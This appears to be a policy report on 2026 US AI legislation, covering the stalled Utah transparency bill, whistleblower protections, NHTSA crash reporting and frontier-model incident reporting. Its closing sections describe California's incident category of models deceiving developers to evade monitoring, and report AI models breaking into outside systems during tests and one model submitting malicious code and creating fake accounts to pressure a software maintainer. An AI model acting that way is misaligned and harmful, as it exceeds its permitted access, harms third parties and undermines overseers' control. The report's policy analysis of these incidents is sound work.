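The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Fiefia told the committee that the bill would not regulate how companies develop AI or micromanage their algorithms. He summed up the demand on companies as "Tell us how you're going to keep the public safe" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

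The full House took up the bill on February 5. Fiefia told members about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life after its maker rushed it to market. Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, then moved to "circle" the bill, which puts it on hold but keeps it on the calendar.

On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, sent Utah's legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). In it, the office declared itself "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The office gave no further explanation and proposed no amendments.

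Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* explains that the order's exception for child safety laws limits only what the White House will ask Congress to override. The exception did not stop officials from lobbying a state legislature, though the order had seemed to promise more tolerance for a bill about children.

The House sent HB 286 back to its Rules Committee on March 3, and the bill died without a vote on March 6, the last day of the session, according to the bill tracker page *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (PRIA, 2026).

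### The arguments over a national standard

The memo contained no argument, so the administration's case has to be inferred from its other statements. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had criticized SB 53 for adding to a patchwork of state rules, and Utah's version would have added to it too. A White House official later told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration wanted partners for a framework that "serves all Americans".

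Schultz made a more specific argument when he told reporters that he understood the administration's concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do" on national security. A biological weapon made with a model's help would be a national problem, not just Utah's, but HB 286 placed no duties on the federal government. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact anything that could harm national security.

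Fiefia replied that he supported a federal standard, but that his job was to protect his constituents and "silencing states is not the answer", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Fifty Republican state lawmakers made a similar case in a letter to Trump, objecting to officials pressing legislators to drop such bills and calling state action consistent with conservative principles, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Utah's leaders, complaining that the White House had not engaged with the bill on its merits.

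The two sides disagreed mainly about what should happen until Congress passed a law. A national standard would save companies some duplicated work, but none existed in early 2026, so the alternative to a state rule was no rule.

### Whether the White House killed HB 286

The memo cannot have caused House members to circle the bill, because they had done so a week earlier. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* puts the memo first, but PRIA and the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group with its own bill tracker, both date the floor action to February 5.

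White House officials may still have influenced it. Axios' mid-February *Scoop* on the Utah memo cited a source who said that officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward, so those talks could have begun before February 5. The source also said that one official had said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

The administration's pressure very probably explains why the bill stayed on hold. Schultz referred to its concerns when he explained the delay. He had also signed the 2025 letter defending states' freedom to regulate AI, so a general preference for federal rules does not explain his position. Melissa McKay, a Utah child safety advocate who supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion "to doom it".

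Utah's leaders had their own objections. Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and needed more study, according to Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026). Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, said it departed from Utah's practice of regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, so this was more than an excuse. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) reported that some of the state's AI policy experts were already worried in January that Fiefia's proposals might slow progress and conflict with the administration.

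Even without White House opposition, HB 286 might have passed the House and failed in the Senate. Fiefia's other major AI bill that year, HB 438, would have set rules for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and the leadership supported it. The House passed it 68–1, but the Senate rejected it 12–15 on March 5, according to the Better Utah Institute. HB 286 went further and had less support from the leadership.

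Legislators on either side could find support in polls. Supporters cited a January poll in which more than 90 percent of Utah voters backed every component of the bill. In a separate survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, 87 percent wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses, but 80 percent said parents were primarily responsible for monitoring children's use of AI.

### Tennessee, Virginia and Florida

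The clearest evidence that the White House changed a transparency bill comes from Tennessee. Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, introduced SB 2171, which at first resembled the laws in California and New York, with added protections for children. At a committee hearing on April 7, 2026, he said that an amendment deleting parts of the bill came "at the suggestion of the White House", after a phone call that morning. He said the bill now covered only chatbots and did not regulate a company simply for being a frontier developer. The amendment removed the provisions that would have collected information about frontier models.

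Nebraska's LB 1083, by Republican Senator Tanya Storer, followed a similar path. It began as a bill on transparency and risk management, but legislators narrowed it to chatbots after White House officials contacted lawmakers. Storer did not publicly explain the change, so its link to the White House contact is only probable. In Missouri, the White House discussed softening an AI liability bill with its conservative sponsor, according to Mitchell, a correspondent for The Daily Signal. That bill did not deal with disclosure.

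The money mattered more in Virginia. Democrats, who controlled the legislature, shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills in 2026, partly because they feared losing federal broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also found that the threat influenced them. Commerce had not yet defined the penalty or listed the laws that would trigger it. It is unknown how many of the bills would have passed without the threat, since legislatures drop most bills every year. Cost alone could explain why Virginia turned its plan to license AI verifiers into a study.

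Florida is a weaker example. DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that passed the state Senate, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to hold a vote and said he agreed with the White House about state AI laws. DeSantis and Perez, both Republicans, had been fighting over immigration, taxes and the budget since early 2025, so Perez had other reasons to deny the governor a victory. The proposals also dealt mostly with how companies could use AI, including rules on people's names and likenesses and parental consent for chatbots.

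Republicans did not always yield to federal pressure. Illinois passed its audit law with broad Republican support in May, five months after Trump's order. Texas had enacted a narrower AI law in 2025 that, among other things, requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, told Bloomberg Government that he was not particularly worried about the federal review.

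The pressure worked best when Republicans controlled the legislature and a few leaders could stop a bill before a vote. A presidential letter has less effect where Republicans are in the minority, because they cannot decide which bills reach the floor, and Democrats in states like New York or Illinois have little to fear from displeasing Trump.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act was the only state law Trump named in the order, and its opponents had been trying to weaken it since its enactment. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 but stated reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Companies objected to its duty of care and to the cost of its impact assessments. Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025, so at a special session in August they postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. They passed the delay more than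 three months before the order, so the order cannot have caused it.

The order may have influenced xAI's lawsuit, filed on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department's request to join it. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between racial or other groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Its argument did not rely on the act's disclosure duties, one of which would have required developers to report known risks of discrimination to the state attorney general.

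In May, legislators replaced the act with the narrower SB 26-189. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* notes that efforts to amend and delay the act were already under way when xAI sued. Business opposition and the governor's doubts would probably have produced a weaker law even without the lawsuit. The lawsuit and the approaching start date made it riskier for the act's defenders to hold out, since they might have lost the whole law in court.

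The new law still covers automated tools that companies use for important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance and health care. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, existing federal and state civil rights laws now set the standard for judging bias in these systems. This removes much of the conflict with federal law the administration complained about. But Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) warns companies that the FTC's draft suggests federal law may preempt the replacement too.

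## Whistleblower protection for AI employees

Whistleblower laws help governments learn what a company's employees know, whereas most of the laws covered so far depend on what the company chooses to write down.

US federal law protects workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud or unsafe aircraft, and most states protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. But many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law. For example, no federal statute prohibits a company from letting an untested model run its internal systems, so an employee who reports this may have no protection.

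### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was making departing employees promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the TIME proposals with Dean Ball, refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

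OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized after the story came out. Although no court or regulator had forced it to, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

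The following month, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. This is the best-known use of whistleblower law by AI employees. It worked only because the agreements themselves may have been illegal, and the same law would not have helped someone worried about a dangerous model.

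Sayidali and colleagues argue that the problem continues. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the firing had nothing to do with her concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so the burden of proof matters a great deal in these cases.

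### What the federal bill would do

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Altman about the agreements in 2024, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. He introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz.

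The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no revenue or compute threshold, so it could protect a nurse who reports a problem with a hospital's diagnostic software as well as an engineer at a frontier developer.

Workers could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger clause would close the gap in existing law. A worker who reasonably but mistakenly believed there was a violation would still be protected.

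The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general and any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer earning $300,000 a year who spent a year out of work would be owed $600,000 in back pay before interest.

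The bill borrows its burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers. The worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This would make it harder for a company to win by offering another plausible reason for a dismissal. The airline law's procedure gives workers only 90 days to file a complaint. The bill seems to keep that limit, although it allows up to six years for the later lawsuit.

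No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into private arbitration first. A company could therefore no longer use an exit agreement to stop a former employee from warning Congress.

### The limits of the bill

The bill doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, although the open letter asked for protection for employees who go public as a last resort. A company could probably still enforce a promise not to criticize it in a newspaper, which was much of what OpenAI's agreements demanded.

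Companies could also dispute what counts as a "substantial and specific danger". Sayidali and colleagues answer that the phrase has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. But courts have not been lenient either. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police in 2004 after telling a newspaper that understaffing made parks less safe. A federal appeals court considered the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm, and a federal board ordered her reinstatement in 2011. An AI researcher might warn of a very serious harm with an unknown probability and no date, and the bill offers no guidance on how judges should weigh that.

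A third weakness is that the disclosure must be "lawful". Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially tell officials about a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly cover someone who hands over secret test results to show a danger that is legal, so a company might argue that such a disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected.

Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, the bill would not create an anonymous channel or pay rewards. It also would not require any official to investigate the warning itself.

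### Why the bill has not moved

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) on the day Grassley introduced it. BillTrack50 lists that referral as the bill's latest action and Democrat Elissa Slotkin as a seventh sponsor. MeriTalk reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both from California, would lead the House version, which became H.R. 3460.

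Supporters tried to get the committee to act. Public interest groups wrote to Senate leaders in June 2025, according to *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Sen. Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups to the HELP chair, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican.

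Grassley and Coons then tried to add nearly identical protections to the defense bill through an amendment filed on June 24, 2026, which GovInfo lists as number 6115. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", so senators could call it up later. They had no chance to do so before negotiations with the House began, because a motion to bring the defense bill to the floor failed 50–46, according to POGO, a watchdog group. By October 6 the two chambers were reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

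The negotiators could add the protections themselves, but at the start of December there was no sign that they had. If they don't, S. 1792 will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The main reason for the delay is probably that the bill's supporters do not control the committee calendar. Grassley chairs a different committee and has no vote in HELP, where Cassidy decides which bills get a markup. Bipartisan sponsorship suggests that a bill would do well in a vote, but it doesn't bring the bill to one. The Chip Security Act also had sponsors in both parties, and it got its 42–0 vote because the House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up.

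Bargaining over state laws may also have played a part. Obernolte, who was to lead the House version of Grassley's bill, later included whistleblower protections in a much larger bill that would override state laws on AI development. Members who want that bill to pass have a reason to keep its popular parts in it. This is an inference, and no sponsor is known to have given this reason.

### The two House proposals

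Section 113 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, June 2, 2026) copies most of S. 1792, including the double back pay and the ban on waivers. However, it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, omitting S. 1792's danger and security clauses. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, likewise describes the section as protecting reports of violations of federal AI law.

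The danger clause may survive through a cross-reference. The draft also protects the kinds of disclosures listed in the federal employee whistleblower statute, including reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court could decide that this applies the broader standard to private companies, or that it has no effect on people who don't work for the government.

The narrower definition would also matter less because the same draft would require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Breaking a framework would then violate federal law, and employees could safely report it. A transparency law can therefore widen whistleblower protection without mentioning employees, by making a company's promises legally binding.

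In July, Rep. Trahan's office published the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, which describes a narrower bill on the most powerful models. None of the summary's nine sections deals with whistleblowers, and the office did not explain the omission there. Committee politics is one plausible explanation. The bill directs reports to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, while S. 1792 went to the Senate's labor committee. Adding employment protections could have given another committee chair the power to delay the bill. The drafters may also have expected Grassley's amendment to deal with the subject.

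For three years, the June draft would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, which might include California's employee protections. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits, verification and incident reporting but does not list employee protections, so California's would probably remain.

### Protections in the states

SB 53 gives special protection to staff who handle critical safety risks, but not to contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

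SB 53 protects warnings about danger only if they concern catastrophes, but it also protects covered employees who report that a developer has violated SB 53 itself. Sayidali and colleagues are therefore only partly right to criticize the law for protecting nothing but warnings about catastrophes.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. No other measure in the table below has an equivalent.

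New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but workers there can rely on the state's general labor law. Since 2022 that law has protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer broke no law. It also covers individual independent contractors. Workers must usually try to alert the employer before going to the government, with exceptions for emergencies and for people who fear that evidence will be destroyed.

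Illinois added a similar danger clause to its general whistleblower law in 2025. The employee protections in SB 315, its frontier-model law, start on January 1, 2027, so nobody has used them yet.

| | Who can report | What they can report | Anonymous channel | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or violations of SB 53 | Required inside large developers | Court orders and legal fees |
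| New York, general labor law | Employees and individual contractors | Illegal acts, or substantial and specific danger | Attorney general's portal | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for willful retaliation |
| Illinois, general whistleblower law | Employees | Illegal acts, or substantial and specific danger | None required | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, and limited extra damages |
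| S. 1792 (not enacted) | Employees and contractors | Federal violations, security lapses, or failure to respond to a danger | None required | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Great American AI Act draft (not enacted) | Employees and contractors | Federal violations, and possibly dangers | None required | Reinstatement and double back pay |

### One contractor under each law

Suppose a large AI developer hires a freelance safety tester for six months. The developer's published framework promises to test whether each new model can help people develop biological weapons before using the model extensively in its own research. The tester learns that hundreds of engineers already use a new model and that nobody has run the tests. She tells her manager and then the state attorney general, and the company cancels her contract.

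In California, a contractor punished for reporting that an AI company broke its safety framework would probably lose a retaliation case, because SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law protect only employees. Her best argument would be that she was legally an employee, since California has a strict test for who counts as a contractor. A permanent employee in the same role would have a strong case, because breaking the framework violates SB 53.

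New York's general labor law would cover her, and she did alert the company first. For now, she would have to show she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, she could point to a violation of law instead. Illinois's general law would exclude her if she was truly an independent contractor.

S. 1792 would cover her as a contractor, but she would have to argue that skipping the tests was a failure to respond to a specific danger. The company would answer that an untested model is not known to be dangerous. Her case would be much stronger if the company's previous model had already given useful help in such tests. The Great American AI Act draft would make her case easier, because breaking the framework would be a federal violation and she would not have to prove a danger.

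### Use so far

SB 53's employee protections have been in force since January 2026, and no lawsuit under them appears to be public. That could mean companies have not retaliated, employees don't trust the law, or the two sides have settled disputes privately. From 2027, the California attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of reports from covered employees. These summaries will be the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

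New York's frontier-model law has not yet taken effect, but in September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Because the complaints are confidential, the public may not hear about them unless her office brings a case.

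## AI incident reporting and databases

Incident reporting laws require companies themselves to report when something has gone wrong, whereas whistleblower laws protect employees who report what a company would rather keep quiet. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order began under Biden and is still in force under Trump. Members of Congress have proposed voluntary reporting systems for AI in general, and three states have passed laws that make reporting compulsory for frontier models.

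### How the crash order works

The federal vehicle safety statute already let NHTSA order anyone to file reports or answer questions, so the agency did not need a new law to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The Commerce Department had a weaker legal basis for the reports it sought on AI training because it relied on a 1950 statute about defense supplies.

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it, currently 106. It covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. It also covers automated driving systems, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, which do all the driving, at least under certain conditions.

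The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. Without the 30-second window, a company could say that a human was driving if the system handed back control just before the collision.

Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If another driver taps a robotaxi at a red light and causes $400 of damage, the operator doesn't have to report it.

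The reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified it. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as data files, which name the company and describe the crash. Companies can ask to keep only three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative.

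### What the reports led to, and Tesla's objection

By December 2024, NHTSA had data on more than 2,700 crashes. The agency said the data had influenced nine recalls and ten investigations into six companies, according to a Reuters article that Carrier Management (2024) reprinted. Two former employees told Reuters that the reports were pivotal to the investigations behind Tesla's 2023 recalls. NHTSA also fined Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, $1.5 million for failing to report a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

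Tesla had the most to lose from crash reporting because it accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by mid-October 2024 and more than four in five of all the driver-assistance crashes (MPR News, 2025). Tesla considered this unfair because its cars send it detailed crash data almost immediately, while other carmakers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. It also has far more cars on the road with these systems.

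Tesla is right that the totals are misleading. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company with better data may report more crashes, and that the files don't show how many miles each company's vehicles drove. A carmaker with 100 crashes in a billion miles has a lower crash rate than one with 20 crashes in 50 million miles, but it looks worse in the data.

Publishing mileage would answer much of this complaint, but NHTSA declined to collect it in 2026, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rate safety performance. Tesla wanted the reports ended, which would have removed that warning along with the misleading comparison.

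### What the Trump administration kept

Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump win in 2024. Soon afterward, a transition team working on car policy recommended dropping the reports as "excessive" data collection. One of Reuters' sources said Tesla executives had already concluded that they would need a change of administration to get rid of the requirement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most other large carmakers, also called the rule burdensome. A Trump adviser said the recommendations came from outsiders with no role in setting policy.

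On April 24, 2025, NHTSA loosened the order instead of ending it. The new version took effect on June 16, with these main changes:

- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, where they used to have one.
- A Level 2 crash no longer counts just because a vehicle needed towing.
- Minor crashes of automated driving systems count only if they meet the new conditions on damage.
- When several companies know about the same crash, usually only one has to report it.
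- Companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly form confirming it.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives a good reason for the first change. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The towing change removes more information, and it helps Tesla because Tesla reports most Level 2 crashes. The agency estimates that the changes and the companies' growing experience have cut the yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

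Even under the looser order, NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including about 3,700 first reports of Level 2 crashes and about 5,400 first reports of crashes involving automated driving systems. The rest will be updates. The rapid growth of automated fleets explains much of the total. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, counted only 1,493 separate crashes of such vehicles in the four years to June 2025.

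In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. Most comments supported an extension, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). One commenter asked the agency to stop collecting Level 2 reports, but it refused, saying that these had informed numerous investigations. It also argued that consistent federal reporting would help supplant "an onerous patchwork of State laws". Administration officials made the same complaint about a patchwork when they opposed California's SB 53, but NHTSA used it to support a compulsory federal disclosure rule.

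The order lasts three years from April 2025, and a future NHTSA could let it expire. The White House budget office must also approve federal forms that collect information from the public, and a company can ignore a form without current approval. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to undo, but it doesn't appear to have published a draft.

### The federal incident bills

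Two bills in 2024 would have created something similar for AI in general, with voluntary reporting. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Secure AI Act on May 1. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, add AI to its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws. It would also have set up tracking of AI incidents that companies chose to share. *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) cites aviation as an industry where incident reporting has strengthened safety culture.

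The bill had industry support. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2024) published praise from ITI, a technology trade group, and a statement from IBM that urged Congress to fund the tracking systems adequately. Funding was a concern because NIST had fallen far behind that year in processing ordinary software flaws. The Senate Commerce Committee received the bill the day it was introduced but never acted on it. According to BillTrack50, the bill died when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

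The House bill got a little further. Representatives Deborah Ross and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act in September 2024. It too would have updated the vulnerability database, but NIST would only have studied whether voluntary incident reporting was needed (House Science Committee, 2024). The committee approved it by voice vote within a week. *House science advances two AI bills* (Axios, 2024) reported that Obernolte promised to fight for time on the House floor. Little more than three months of the session remained, however, and the House never voted on the bill.

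Neither bill appears to have faced organized opposition. They probably failed because few people wanted them badly enough. According to AGORA's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), the House bill applied mainly to the government, so companies had no strong reason to fight it or lobby for it. The crash order survived a powerful opponent, partly because it was already in force and NHTSA investigations depended on it.

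Ross and Beyer tried again on June 18, 2026, with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican. Their new bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), replaces "incident" with the broader "flaw", which can include a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone. NIST would run a voluntary program to collect reports of flaws, write common definitions and build a national database. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0. To become law, it must pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

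### What the states count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois do require reports, but only about the most powerful models. California's duty is the only one that was in force in 2026, since the other two start on January 1, 2027. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
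2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The fourth kind of incident, listed in National Law Review's summary of the act, is the only one that doesn't require harm. But the statute limits it to deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

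All frontier developers must report incidents, even if their revenue is below $500 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The fines apply only to large developers.

California allows 15 days from discovery to report an AI incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Reports go to emergency management agencies in California and Illinois, and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and New York and Illinois will probably treat them similarly.

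| | NHTSA's crash order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A crash with the system on, above a low level of harm | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer |
| When the clock starts | When the company hears of a possible crash | When the developer discovers an incident |
| Deadline | Five days, or monthly for minor crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
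| What the public gets | Monthly data naming each company | From 2027, a yearly summary without names |
| Maximum penalty | About $139 million for a related series | $1 million per violation |

### One theft under three laws

If a large developer discovered on March 1, 2027, that an intruder had copied the weights of its best model, and nobody had been hurt, the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident in California, under the definition that Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes. The same is true in New York and probably in Illinois, so the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states, even if a foreign army had the model.

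On April 10, the developer learns that criminals used the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. The theft is now reportable, and the developer must notify New York and Illinois by April 13 and California by April 25. If the criminals are about to attack a second hospital, California's 24-hour rule requires the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority by April 11.

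The state would then learn about the theft six weeks late, or later if the developer disputed the cause of death. Other bills would have required an earlier report. Utah's HB 286 covered any unauthorized access to weights, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators first passed covered some incidents that hurt no one. Shareholders may learn about the theft before state officials do, because federal securities rules require public companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material.

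One argument for the narrow definition is that companies face constant intrusion attempts, and reports of trivial ones could overwhelm a small state office. But stealing a frontier model's weights is not trivial, and the state could do more about it before anyone used the weights than after.

### The 2026 intrusions

California officials said that the first case in SB 53's first year, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, fell below the law's reporting threshold. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and assessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models, according to CNN's *An AI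 model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic's four cases caused no known deaths or injuries, so the first three kinds of incident don't apply. The remaining kind is deception, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the cases almost certainly fall outside the law.

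A fifth case comes closer to counting under SB 53. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a Claude model it was testing had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. But the model deceived a stranger, and SB 53 counts only deception of the model's developer.

SB 53 therefore probably required no report about any of these cases. The public learned about them because the companies and the British institute chose to publish accounts, and in OpenAI's case the state attorney general has used subpoenas and a lawsuit to get more information. Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, but the companies decided when to publish and what to include. Hugging Face, as a victim, could also speak publicly about what happened, but a less visible target might not.

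California could have used a simpler trigger for incident reports. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes without deciding whether the software was dangerous or at fault. An equivalent AI rule would require a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, with a short deadline if it does damage and a monthly one if it doesn't. SB 1047 and HB 286 relied instead on whether an incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe, which a company could dispute. In 2026, however, NHTSA decided against collecting near misses because of the extra burden.

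There are no public figures on how many reports Cal OES received in 2026, and the law doesn't require any until the first yearly summary in 2027. The office may have received several reports or none. (The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on the most powerful models, has its own reporting clause.)

### Confidential reports and public databases

An agency that receives a confidential report can investigate, warn other companies or call the police, but outsiders can't use the report to look for patterns or to check whether the agency acted on it.

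Tesla's robotaxis show how much it matters whether crash details are published. Tesla launched the service in Austin in June 2025 and marked every crash narrative as confidential, which no other operator of automated vehicles did. Reporters could still count the crashes, as in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), but the public could not tell who was to blame.

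Tesla later released all 17 narratives, which Electrek reviewed in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In many cases, another driver had hit a stopped Tesla. In two others, a remote human operator had taken over from the software and driven the car into a metal fence or a construction barricade. By withholding the narratives, Tesla had hidden evidence in its favor as well as a problem with its backup system.

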